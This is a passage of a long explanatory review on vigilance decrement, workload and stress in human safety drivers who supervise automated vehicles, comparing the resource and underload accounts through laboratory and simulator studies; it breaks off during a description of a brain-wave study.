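# Vigilance and stress in back-up drivers who wait for rare, unpredictable takeovers

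## What a back-up driver does and how vigilance and stress are measured

A back-up driver supervises a vehicle that is driving itself and must take control if it fails. Some are safety drivers, whom companies developing self-driving cars pay to sit behind the wheel of test vehicles. Others do it unpaid in their own cars, whenever they switch on a driving system that still needs supervision. Most of a journey requires no visible action from them, but they may have only a few seconds to brake or steer, with little or no notice. These takeovers become rarer as the software improves, but drivers still cannot predict them. Some researchers and drivers expect this to cause strain, while others expect drowsy disengagement, and the remedy for one could easily make the other worse.

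### A shift behind the wheel

Job advertisements show how long back-up drivers work. In 2019 the NZ Herald quoted one from Transdev, a public transport company developing self-driving shuttles, which sought an operator in Phoenix, Arizona, to work six to eight hours a day, "alone, five days a week", and "able to sit still for long periods of time". Recent postings are similar. In March 2026 the developer Avride advertised ten-and-a-half-hour shifts in Dallas, four days a week, for people who would stay "alert and distraction free" (ResumeGeni, *Safety Driver*, 2026). SimplyHired's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Driver* lists an eight-hour day in Austin, and CareerBuilder's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator (AM/PM)* lists four to eight hours of driving per shift.

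Drivers spend only part of a ten-hour shift on watch, because they also inspect vehicles, write reports and sometimes drive by hand. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight Chinese companies, and found that a stint at the wheel typically lasted no more than an hour before a break. Anyone applying laboratory results to this job needs to know how long each stint lasts, which job advertisements rarely state.

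Some safety drivers work alone and some share the car with an engineer or a second driver. Where they put their hands depends on the employer: according to Vault, a careers publisher, company policy decides whether the hands rest on the wheel or near it. Joe VanOflen of the start-up Drive.ai, whom Robitzki quotes in *A Self-Driving Car’s Human Operator Says He Takes Over*, kept one hand on the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals so as not to "waste a second". The wheel turned under VanOflen's hand as the car steered. (That can hurt. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) mentions a test driver whose hand a fast-turning wheel caught and bent.)

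Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues explain in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that while the company's cars drive themselves, test drivers watch them move through traffic and judge whether a situation may be beyond their current abilities. The drivers do not navigate, plan a path or control the car during this time. They have to follow both the road and the car's probable response to it. Andrew Dykman, who supervised shuttles for the start-up May Mobility, told the NZ Herald that this was a higher mental load than driving, because "you're thinking about what the car [will] do".

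Occasionally the driver takes over from the automation by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. For 23 of the 26 drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed, doing so immediately shut the automation off. Many takeovers are undramatic. VanOflen rarely stepped in to avoid a crash, and more often did so because a passenger was tired of waiting for the car to change lanes. Others are frightening, at least at first. Jesse Clifton, who had spent two and a half years in self-driving cars when the NZ Herald spoke to him, said that after early incidents "your heart would really start racing" and the driver would pull over for a few minutes to calm down. By the time of the interview, this reaction had mostly gone.

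Drivers also partly decide how often takeovers happen. One of the Chinese drivers worked for a company that wanted staff to hold back so that engineers could record what the car would do on its own. Another had a manager who insisted that drivers take over at the first sign of trouble. The number of takeovers therefore depends on both the software and how readily the driver steps in. If a fleet's takeovers become rarer, the cars may have improved, or the company may have told its drivers to wait longer. In the second case, each remaining takeover probably comes later and closer to a collision.

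### Who must watch and who may wait

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels relevant to a back-up driver are 2 to 4, which *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) summarizes as follows. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the human monitors the road and acts as the fallback. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but the human is still the fallback. At Level 4, the system is its own fallback within the conditions it was designed for.

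The owner of a Level 2 car must therefore watch all the time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name, as *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. A Level 3 driver is allowed to wait for a takeover request, which is a warning from the vehicle to take control. In a simulator study of Level 3 driving, *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022), the experimenters told participants that they did not need to monitor the road until a request came, and gave them other tasks to do in the meantime. Researchers do not apply the labels consistently. McWilliams and Ward, for example, count Level 3 as partial automation and write that its drivers must monitor the vehicle. What participants had to do is therefore a more reliable guide to an experiment than the level named in its title.

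Safety drivers fit the scale badly, because a level describes the system as designed and they work in systems still being tested. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and a finished Level 4 car needs no one at the wheel, but the person testing one has to watch continuously. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the Level 3 cars actively handed control to the driver when they met something too hard. Drivers of the Level 4 cars got less warning, because those cars went into a safe state, such as pulling over, and any takeover was up to the driver.

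Back-up drivers have to guard against silent failures, in which the automation fails without issuing a takeover request and the driver must notice the failure unprompted. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) describes the response to a request as a sequence in which the driver notices it, interprets it, looks back to the road, chooses an action, carries it out and steadies the vehicle. A silent failure makes the start of this sequence harder because no chime alerts the driver. The only sign may be that the car is not slowing for a pedestrian when it should, and the driver has to recognise this while there is still room to stop. Quick responses to requests in an experiment are therefore weak evidence that drivers would catch silent failures.

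### Rare and unpredictable

An event is rare if its average frequency is low, and unpredictable if no usable information shows when it will happen. An event can be one without the other, though people often confuse the two. A leap day is rare but predictable. Text messages from friends are frequent, but most people can't predict when they will arrive.

Better software makes takeovers rarer, but it does not by itself give the back-up driver more notice of them. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis in which one partially automated vehicle on real roads needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every few hours at motorway speed.

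Experience can help drivers anticipate some takeovers. One of the Chinese drivers knew an intersection where the car kept failing, and another said it took about a year to get to know the car and predict it better. But each software update changes the car's behaviour, and a third driver complained that even the engineers did not know when a new version might malfunction. As engineers fix faults, takeovers may also become harder to foresee as well as rarer, because the easiest faults to fix are those that recur at a known place, which drivers have learned to expect.

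### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

The study of long watches began during the Second World War, when British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more echoes as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task. The watcher sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face, while a pointer moved round it in small jumps, one each second. Whenever the pointer made a double jump, the watcher had to press a key. There were twelve double jumps among the roughly 1,800 movements in each half-hour, and the gaps between them ranged from less than a minute to ten minutes.

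A double jump was easy to see for anyone paying attention, but watchers missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in every half-hour after that. This decline in detection over a watch is called the vigilance decrement, a term that also covers slower responses. Vigilance here means keeping attention on a task for a long time in order to detect infrequent events. Psychiatrists use the word for a heightened alertness to threat, as Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues point out in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020). McWilliams and Ward later reported that most of the decrement comes in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off, so even an hour-long stint is long enough for the full decrement to occur.

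Mackworth's famous experiment compared the beginning of a watch with the end while the number of signals stayed the same throughout, so it does not show what happens when signals become rarer. Its watchers had 24 signals an hour, far more than most back-up drivers now face, and missing a double jump did not put them in danger.

Researchers have since looked for the vigilance decrement in cars. In one study that McWilliams and Ward review, 22 people drove on a real highway and pressed a button whenever a small device vibrated. They responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving by hand, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Other researchers stage an emergency in a simulator, such as a parked van pulling out, and time the driver's response. The vibrations may keep the driver alert and so distort the measurement. Frequent staged emergencies have the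 same effect, but staging only one or two gives the researcher very little data to analyse. None of the 20 studies in the review used a drive longer than an hour, so they could not test takeovers that happen only once in days or weeks of driving.

Google's early trials are only partly evidence about vigilance, though they are sometimes presented that way. In 2012 and 2013, the company lent employees an experimental highway-driving system after two hours of training and filmed them using it. Favaro and colleagues report careless behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes. Some of that gap arises because a longer session leaves more time for at least one lapse. The lapses also included long use of personal devices, which is a choice to stop watching, whereas Mackworth's watchers missed pointer jumps they were trying to see. Researchers call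 the drivers' behaviour complacency, meaning that a person checks an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants.

### Measuring workload and stress

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Stress is the distress, worry and bodily arousal a task or threat produces. A dull job can have a low workload and still be distressing, so researchers cannot infer one from the other.

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After the drive, the participant rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration on 21-point scales, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. Scores are often lower after automated driving than after manual driving. Because the index gives one score for the whole drive, it suits steady work better than a long quiet drive with a few alarming seconds. Low demand and high effort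 can also offset each other in the total, so the score may not show that a driver with almost nothing to do is struggling to stay attentive. The frustration rating covers stress, among other things, so the workload score also slightly reflects stress.

Many driving researchers measure stress with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ), usually before and after a drive. It has three main scales: engagement (energy, motivation and concentration), distress (tension, low mood and lack of confidence) and worry (intrusive and self-directed thoughts). A changed "stress state" may only be a drop in engagement, which drivers commonly report after a period of automated driving. Researchers would want to see distress rise too before calling that stress. McWilliams and Ward add that filling in the form beforehand may make people more conscious of their own state during the drive.

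Both questionnaires depend on memory and candour, and candour is a particular problem with employees. Of the 26 drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. That may well be true, but drivers whose employers punish inattention would have reason to say so regardless, and the researchers concede that some may have been unwilling to admit lapses.

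Bodily measures avoid that problem, but their readings can have several causes. Heart rate tends to rise with mental load, and on a real highway drivers had lower heart rates under partial automation than when driving by hand. In a simulator, drivers with lower heart rates reacted more slowly to critical events. But fear also raises heart rate, and studies outside automated driving have linked a raised rate to mind-wandering. An average over an hour will also hide the short burst that Clifton described. Skin conductance is better at catching such bursts, because electrodes on the fingers or palm register the small changes in sweating that follow a startling event within a few seconds. These changes show that the person became aroused but not why, so alarm, effort and pleasant excitement can look alike. A warm car or a moving hand can also distort the reading.

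Proponents of each of the five explanations below can cite some of these measures as support. The first is that watching is hard work, so hours of sustained attention tire and distress drivers even while they sit still. The second is that drivers have too little to do and become tired and disengaged, which researchers call passive fatigue. The third is that people who almost never meet a failure stop expecting one, look less carefully and miss more of the failures that occur. The fourth is that drivers are stressed because they cannot foresee the next takeover and so have no safe moment to relax. The fifth is that much of the strain comes from working conditions, such as long shifts, isolation and blame for accidents, and would ease if employers changed them.

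## The view that watching is hard and stressful work

According to the resource account of vigilance, a back-up driver works hard the whole time, even on a quiet road where they seem to be resting. The driver must keep checking cars, pedestrians and junctions for signs that the automation is about to fail, and this checking uses up attention faster than it recovers. As the drive goes on, the driver therefore becomes worse at detecting these signs and more distressed, even if the car never makes a mistake.

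The main statement of this view is *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008). They argue against the older idea that watching takes little effort and that people fail at it because understimulation lowers their arousal. Their review covers workload ratings, blood flow in the brain, studies of stress and comparisons of different watching tasks.

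If this account is right, better software would do little to reduce the driver's stress until the car became reliable enough for the driver to stop watching. The effort goes into checking, and the amount of checking depends on how much is happening on the road, not on how often the car fails. As long as a silent failure could come at any moment, the driver has as much to check each hour in a car that fails once a month as in one that fails once a day.

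### What watching uses up

Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, trace this view to a model that Parasuraman and Davies developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In this model, people have a limited capacity for processing information, which they allocate to whatever they are doing. A long watch drains that capacity and leaves no time to replenish it. Helton and Russell (2015) add that the theory concerns specific executive processes, not a general store of willpower. On this theory, a safety driver's vigilance should therefore decline even if the driver badly wants to stay alert.

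A theory like this can easily become circular. If falling performance is the only sign that resources have run out, then saying they have run out doesn't explain why performance fell. Its supporters need independent evidence that this has happened.

One kind of evidence comes from comparing watching tasks that rely on memory with tasks that don't. A watcher can see from the screen alone that one of two lines is taller than the other, but has to remember the lines' usual height to notice that both are slightly taller. Parasuraman and Davies argued that the memory tasks use more capacity, and in later experiments performance on these tasks fell more when researchers made conditions harder. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, a 2026 paper, similarly reports that accuracy fell faster over time when people had to keep locations in mind.

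Supervising a self-driving car seems closer to the memory task, because the driver compares what the car is doing with what it should be doing, and nothing on the road shows the latter. A car that brakes late for a crossing looks normal to anyone who doesn't remember how early it usually brakes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the competing theories, adds that lack of sleep appears to worsen the effect of high demand, which matters for people on long or early shifts.

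Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews found that people also rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and higher when the task requires more processing. Distress rises over a watch while engagement falls, and both changes are larger on harder tasks. Grier and colleagues (2003) used workload and stress questionnaires to challenge the suggestion that watchers slip into a mindless routine, since people who respond mindlessly should not report strenuous effort.

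### Blood flow in the brain

Researchers can test the theory without relying on what people say by measuring blood flow in the brain. In the experiments that Warm and colleagues reviewed in 2009, a small ultrasound probe in a headband measured how fast blood moved through the main artery on each side of the brain. When brain tissue works harder, it produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the vessels and increases blood flow. The probe cannot show which region is active, but people can wear it through a long watch without lying still in a scanner.

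In a 1998 experiment, observers watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes, doing either the comparison task or the memory task described above. Detection and blood velocity both fell over the half-hour. Velocity was higher overall in the memory task, as the theory predicts if that task demands more. In a control group that looked at the same lines with nothing to detect, blood velocity held steady. This last result is hard to explain by understimulation, because the control group had even less to do.

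In another experiment, observers spent 40 minutes watching a simulated air traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Three of the four groups heard a voice say "LOOK" when they should expect a collision course within about ten seconds. This cue was always right for one group, 80% reliable for another and 40% reliable for the third. Only the group with perfect cues kept up its detection rate to the end. The 80% group finished next best, followed by the 40% group and then the group without cues.

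The researchers' explanation is that observers with perfect cues could rest their attention between warnings, while everyone else had to keep watching. Hearing the voice was not enough to sustain performance, since the 80% and 40% groups heard it too and still declined. A perfect cue resembles a takeover request that always comes when needed. If the comparison holds, a car that usually warns its driver saves much less effort than one that always does, because its driver still has to watch for failures that come without warning.

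The blood-flow evidence has gaps, though. When the aircraft were easy to see, cues did not affect blood velocity. When the aircraft were faint, the expected pattern appeared only on the right side of the brain. Warm and colleagues suggest that the measure responds only when a task is hard enough. In a 12-minute version of a vigilance task, detection declined while blood velocity and oxygen levels stayed flat. They think the physiological decline may take longer to appear. If so, the measure may miss the period that most needs explaining, because most of the vigilance decrement comes in the first 15 minutes, according to McWilliams and Ward.

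Even where the two fall together, it isn't clear which causes the other. Blood flow would presumably fall in someone whose attention had run out, but also in someone who had gradually stopped trying. It stayed steady in the control group, so the passage of time alone can't explain the fall, but a loss of effort still could, because the controls were making no effort to begin with.

### The Texas Tech driving experiments

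The psychologists Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton continued this research in a driving simulator at Texas Tech University. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), they had participants supervise an automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards the car would not detect. Participants found 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing, and found it hard to stay engaged.

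That experiment showed that detection declined during the watch, but not why. Watchers would miss more hazards toward the end whether the task was too demanding (overload) or not demanding enough (underload). To test these explanations, the team varied how demanding the watching was in a 2019 follow-up. If overload causes the decline, a more demanding watch should produce worse detection and a steeper decline. If underload causes it, detection should suffer more in the easier watch, which should be more boring.

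Sixty licensed drivers took part, with an average age of just under 20. Each sat in a simulated Level 2 car that drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy rural road. Other cars stood at the intersections. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw a car sticking out. Each car was visible for about a third of a second.

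The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 15. Two groups passed a stopped car every two seconds, or 1,200 cars in 40 minutes, 64 of them dangerous. The other two passed one every four seconds, or 600 cars, 32 of them dangerous. Within each pair, one group knew that the cars would alternate between the left and right sides of the road, while the other could not tell which side would come next.

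Detection was worse when the cars came faster and when drivers could not predict the side. It also fell over time in the sample as a whole, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second. According to the paper, the drop from the first ten minutes to the last was 6% in the easiest condition and 20% in the hardest. Rice University's press release, *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), reports a range of 7 to 21% and adds that even in the first ten minutes drivers caught at most about 88% of the hazards.

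Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload was the likely cause, but their results support this less firmly than the figures of 6% and 20% suggest. People can be expected to make more mistakes on a harder task whether the cause is overload or underload. A faster decline in performance on the harder task would be stronger evidence for overload. The average decline was faster on that task, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers say they may have had too few participants to detect it, which is plausible with 15 in each group.

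Resource theorists' second argument comes from signal detection theory. A driver can miss more hazards by becoming worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, or by becoming more reluctant to press the button. Researchers separate these causes by looking at false alarms as well as misses. A driver who has only become more reluctant will make fewer false alarms along with fewer detections, while a driver who has become worse at telling the cars apart will do worse overall. Resource theorists regard that loss of discrimination as a sign of exhausted attention.

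Both changes happened in the 2019 experiment, and the growth in caution was larger. Some of that growth may have come from the practice drive, in which 10% of the cars were dangerous, compared with about 5% in the real drive. Drivers may have learned to press often in practice, then lost the habit during the first few minutes of the real drive. The researchers reasonably point out that this cannot explain the loss of discrimination, but their measure of discrimination also has a weakness. About 11% of the scores included no false alarms. A driver who makes none cannot make fewer, so any further caution shows up only as extra misses, which the formula can wrongly count as a loss of ability.

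The stress results are also mixed. Distress rose in all four groups, and the drivers rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration above the midpoint of the scale. But the groups with more to inspect reported no more workload or distress than those with less, although Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews had found that both rise with task difficulty. The 2019 paper suggests that the questionnaires were not sensitive enough. It also raises the more worrying possibility that drivers cannot feel when a more demanding road is making them worse at the job. If so, asking safety drivers whether they are fit to continue would be a poor way to decide when they should stop.

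None of the four groups sat in the simulator without having to look for hazards, so some of the distress may have come from spending 40 minutes in a dark room without a phone or watch, not knowing how long the drive would last.

### A hazard every minute

On average, the drivers in the 2019 experiment met a dangerous car every 38 or 75 seconds. The driver of the partially automated vehicle mentioned earlier had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. In the 40-mile simulated drive, the drivers met 120 to 400 times as many hazards as that rate would produce.

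A resource theorist can reasonably reply that the effort comes from inspecting every car, whether or not it is a hazard. But the inspection task was itself very unusual. Few roads present a stopped car every two seconds, each visible for a third of a second and dangerous or safe depending on a few centimetres. A real back-up driver usually has longer to look, and can pay less attention on an empty stretch and more near a junction. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving. The Texas Tech experiments increase that overlap mainly by making the drive more like Mackworth's clock.

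Greenlee and colleagues accept that their road was simpler than real ones and that curves, dense traffic or scenery might change the result. They also answer the broader complaint that the decrement is a product of artificial displays. The Texas Tech drivers' performance declined even though they were moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene. In a 2014 experiment by other researchers, people who watched while moving through such a scene kept up their performance, which seemed to show that realism prevents the decline. The Texas Tech result shows that movement and depth are not enough to prevent a decrement, although the study did not measure how large it would be on a real road at a real event rate.

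The participants were also very different from professional safety drivers. They took part for course credit, had held a licence for about three and a half years on average, and did the task in what KTTZ, a Texas radio station, described as a closet-sized room. Missing a hazard had no consequences for them. A safety driver has training, a wage and a strong interest in not crashing, all of which might help them stay alert. But a safety driver also has to keep watch for a full shift, much longer than the participants' 40 minutes. Helton and Russell's point about willpower suggests that motivation has limits, but the simulator studies cannot show what those limits are for someone whose job and safety are at stake.

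### Effort or boredom

High workload ratings do not necessarily mean that the watching itself is hard. People may report high workload because the task demands a lot of processing, or because they are bored and it takes effort to keep bringing their attention back to the screen. *Vigilance, Workload, and Boredom* calls these explanations the direct-cost and indirect-cost views.

The same paper describes an attempt to separate the two, in which observers listened to a piece of music during a watch. The music made them less bored but did not lower their workload ratings. If the effort came mainly from fighting boredom, those ratings should have fallen too. In an earlier experiment, reducing the amount of information to process lowered workload but did not change boredom. Together, these results are fairly good evidence for the direct-cost view. The music also had no effect on distress or loss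 of engagement, so relieving boredom was not enough to remove the stress.

The indirect-cost view persists. In *How Effortful Is Boredom?*, Radtke, Wolff and Martarelli (2025) start from the idea that boredom, as well as difficulty, can make a task require effort, and use changes in pupil size to study it. Their question matters for back-up drivers, whose stretches without incident last far longer than a laboratory watch. Music that relieves boredom in one session might do little for a driver in the third week of a job.

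The experimenter's instructions can also change the ratings. In a thesis on boredom and vigilance, Sawin gave one group instructions that emphasized detecting critical flickers on a screen, and told another to relax and respond to any flickers they noticed. The group told to relax reported less workload, frustration and stress, but performance declined in both groups. Sawin concluded that participants are sensitive to what experimenters expect of them, which makes the questionnaires seem less trustworthy as a measure of the task.

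Another reading of this result is more favorable to the resource account. People who were told to relax may have tried less hard and so felt less stress, which would mean the stress came from the effort of watching, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews maintain. On either reading, the instructions changed how people felt but did not prevent the decline. An employer who keeps reminding safety drivers to stay alert may be adding to their stress without making them much more vigilant.

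### When doing more helps

A simple overload theory has the most trouble explaining results from studies that gave drivers more to do, some of them by the Texas Tech team itself. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compared people supervising an automated car with people driving by hand, using a similar task with stopped cars. According to the summary in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), the manual drivers' detection did not change over time, while the drivers in the automated car made more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. The same paper mentions a 2023 experiment in which performance on a detection task also fell more steeply with automation on.

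This strengthens the case that supervising a car wears vigilance down. But the manual drivers had to steer and control their speed as well as look for hazards, so if attention is used up in proportion to the work, they should have declined faster. A defender of the theory could say that steering is so well practised that it takes almost no executive capacity. That would explain why the manual drivers did no worse than the others, but not why they did better. To explain that, the theory seems to need the added idea that steering keeps people engaged.

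Eddine and colleagues' own experiment supports the same conclusion. Their 27 participants drove a simulator past roadside billboards, ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with automation, and then took a surprise memory test. They looked at more of the billboards, and recognised more of them afterwards, when the automation was on, so they evidently had attention to spare for the scenery. Ten minutes is perhaps too short for depletion to set in, so this is better evidence about the start of a supervised drive than about the end.

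Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested the two theories more directly. They showed 117 participants a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive in which 68 of 1,350 oncoming cars crossed the centre line. Participants pressed a key whenever they saw a car cross. One group did only this. Another also answered eight simple general-knowledge questions spread over the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third answered eight questions about the road instead, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

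The general-knowledge group caught about 98% of the hazards, while the other two groups caught between 94% and 95%. Its detection rate also held steady after an early dip, though its reactions slowed like everyone else's. Overload alone doesn't fit these results, because both sets of questions should then have made performance worse. Underload alone doesn't fit them either, because the questions about the road should have been at least as engaging as the general-knowledge ones, yet they brought no benefit. Mishler and Chen argue that the road questions roused the drivers but also competed for their visual attention, and that the two effects cancelled out. They conclude that depletion and disengagement both contribute to the decline.

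Their stress scores fit that conclusion. Distress rose over the drive in all three groups, as the resource account predicts, but on average engagement fell more than distress rose. The drop in detection was also modest, from about 99% in the first quarter of the drive to about 94% in the last.

The general-knowledge questions came only every five or six minutes, and never at the same time as a hazard. Mishler and Chen think they may have worked as short breaks. If so, resource theory could still explain the result, since a break lets tired attention recover. But a question also gives a bored driver something to think about, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

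## The view that the driver has too little to do

The underload account explains why some drivers kept watch better when they also had to steer or answer a few easy questions. Steering and using the pedals keep drivers alert and thinking about the road. Without that work, their arousal and engagement fall, their minds wander, and they eventually get drowsy. They may then miss a failure or notice it too late.

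On this view, better software makes the driver's job harder to do well. As engineers fix faults, the driver has to act even less often, and spends hours sitting in a car that drives competently.

McWilliams and Ward describe the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at a moderate load and worse towards either end. They think driving research has concentrated on overload. The curve is plausible, but researchers can fit almost any result to it unless they specify beforehand where supervising a car falls on it.

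### Fatigue, shrinking attention and mind-wandering

Supporters of the account disagree about what low demand does to a person. Desmond and Hancock (2001) proposed that it causes passive fatigue, which they traced to "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements". The person watches but hardly ever moves a control. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues quote this definition in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013) and contrast passive fatigue with active fatigue, which comes from constantly adjusting the wheel and pedals, as on a busy motorway.

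Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory concerns attentional capacity rather than tiredness. According to *Attention and automation*, this capacity shrinks when workload falls. A driver with little to do would therefore have less attention available, even when trying hard. If a pedestrian then stepped out, the driver would suddenly need more attention before that capacity had recovered.

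A driver whose mind wanders still has attention available but directs it to something else, such as dinner or an argument at home. Psychologists explain this in several ways. A bored driver's mind may wander unnoticed, or the driver may choose to let it wander as a rest, or may judge that watching isn't worth the attention it takes.

These explanations differ in how soon the impairment should start and how long it should last. Passive fatigue should build during a drive and persist after the driver takes the wheel. Attention should shrink within minutes of switching on the automation and recover as demand returns, although a takeover may leave only seconds for recovery. Mind wandering can start at any time and can end immediately if something catches the driver's attention.

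Researchers often don't separate the explanations. Of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's review, five discuss passive fatigue as a cause of the vigilance decrement, one discusses mind-wandering, five discuss both and nine discuss neither. McWilliams and Ward define passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by an undemanding task, a definition that a resource theorist could accept almost unchanged. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes a possible way to reconcile the theories, in which underload theory explains passive fatigue and overload theory explains active fatigue. That doesn't settle which theory applies to the back-up driver, who barely touches the controls but has to inspect everything on the road.

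### Wind gusts and a parked van

Saxby and colleagues compared the two kinds of fatigue. In their first study, 108 students drove a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind. Another sat in a fully automated car and watched two red diamonds on the display, one of which would turn into an arrow if the automation failed, though it never did. A control group drove normally. The students in the automated car rated their workload lowest, and their engagement fell furthest. Those in the wind group rated their workload highest but finished more engaged than the controls.

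The second study tested how well 168 students drove afterwards. After 10 or 30 minutes, the experimenters turned off the wind and the automation, so everyone was driving by hand on a straight, flat road. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Only the students from the automated car were slower to brake and steer, and they were more likely to crash.

Overload is a hard way to explain this delay, because the students with the least work did worst and those with the most work showed no such delay. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the other groups had been steering all along and the automated group had only just gone back to it, so some of the delay may have been rustiness. But the delay persisted after two and a half minutes of manual driving, which suggests lingering fatigue more than a stray thought.

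Saxby and colleagues expected the students in the automated car to report less effort to do well and more avoidance than the controls, but found neither. A disengaged driver may therefore still be trying to do well. These students were watching diamonds rather than junctions and pedestrians. A back-up driver has more to look at, so the study probably shows a purer form of underload than most safety drivers experience.

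### How soon drivers get drowsy

In a simulator study, Vogelpohl and colleagues timed how soon 60 drivers became drowsy (summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2018). Half the drivers slept five hours or less the night before, then drove in the evening until they were noticeably tired. The rest slept eight hours on average and drove for an hour. In each group, some drove by hand and others sat in an automated car. Trained observers watched each driver for one minute in every five, looking for slow blinks, nodding, yawning and face-rubbing.

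Half of the sleep-deprived drivers in the automated car were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes, while those driving by hand took 45 to 50 minutes to get that tired. Among the rested drivers, the automated group reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while the manual group showed almost none in the whole hour. The 35-minute figure is worrying for employers because the Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed typically spent up to an hour at the wheel before a break.

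Vogelpohl's car, however, alerted its drivers when they had to take over. People who can wait for an alert have less reason to watch the road than back-up drivers who must guard against silent failures, and they may get drowsy sooner. When the alert came, in simulated bad weather, drivers in the automated car were slower than manual drivers to check their speed. When a car ahead braked, they tended to slow down in their lane, whereas manual drivers more often moved around it. In its summary, the Association for Psychological Science interprets this as a sign that they had lost track of the neighbouring lanes. They might also have been cautious because they had only just taken control.

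*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) gave drivers more to watch. On a dark simulated road, 28 people each spent an hour driving by hand and an hour supervising an automated car, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In both drives they passed a parked car every four to six seconds and pressed a button if it stuck out into their lane. They rated the automated hour as less work (7.0 against 8.2 on a scale from 0 to 20). But even in the first ten minutes, an eye tracker's measure of eye closure was about two and a half times as high in the automated drive as in the manual one, and by the last ten minutes it was about three times as high.

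The drivers may not have noticed this. They rated themselves only slightly sleepier after the automated hour, and the difference was not statistically significant. But in Vogelpohl's study, drivers' own sleepiness ratings matched the observers' ratings well. If Scanlon's result is the better guide, it is another reason not to rely on safety drivers' own reports of their fitness.

The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Alpha and theta rhythms, which tend to strengthen when people tire or daydream, were stronger under automation, but so were the faster beta rhythms. Scanlon and colleagues cite some research linking frontal beta to poor vigilance and some linking it to the extra effort of staying vigilant. A driver struggling to stay awake might well show both poor vigilance and extra effort.

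Despite this drowsiness, the drivers judged the parked cars correctly about 99% of the time in both drives. The researchers think the task was too easy, since each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds. The frequent cars may also have given the drivers enough to do to maintain their performance, which a real back-up driver on an empty road would not have.

Chong and Baldwin suggest that low demand might lead to these changes through the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that supplies most of the cortex's noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal. As a task becomes less rewarding for the effort it takes, changes in this region's activity make attention broader and more distractible, and daydreaming more likely. If so, rewards should delay fatigue, and a game-like system that rewarded good driving did so in one study of manual driving that they cite. They also cite Körber and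 colleagues, who found that people supervising an automated car had steadily shrinking pupils and reported more mind-wandering by the end. However, Chong and Baldwin associate low arousal with high baseline activity in the locus coeruleus, while the pupil research they cite treats small pupils as a sign of low activity.

### Less attention after five minutes

A change that appears within five minutes is unlikely to be fatigue from a long watch, but it is what Young and Stanton's theory predicts. Their evidence came from sessions of about ten minutes in which drivers also did a visual task. With more automation, drivers looked at the task for longer per correct answer. Young and Stanton took this as a sign of less efficient attention. It could also mean that drivers who didn't have to steer felt no hurry to look back at the road.

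*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) looked for the same effect in the brain. Twenty people each completed six drives of about five minutes, three by hand and three with automation, at different speeds. A tone sounded every second, and they pressed a button for the high-pitched ones, which made up one in five. The researchers measured the P3, a wave of electrical brain activity that peaks around a third of a second after such a tone. A larger P3 usually means the person gave the tone more attention.

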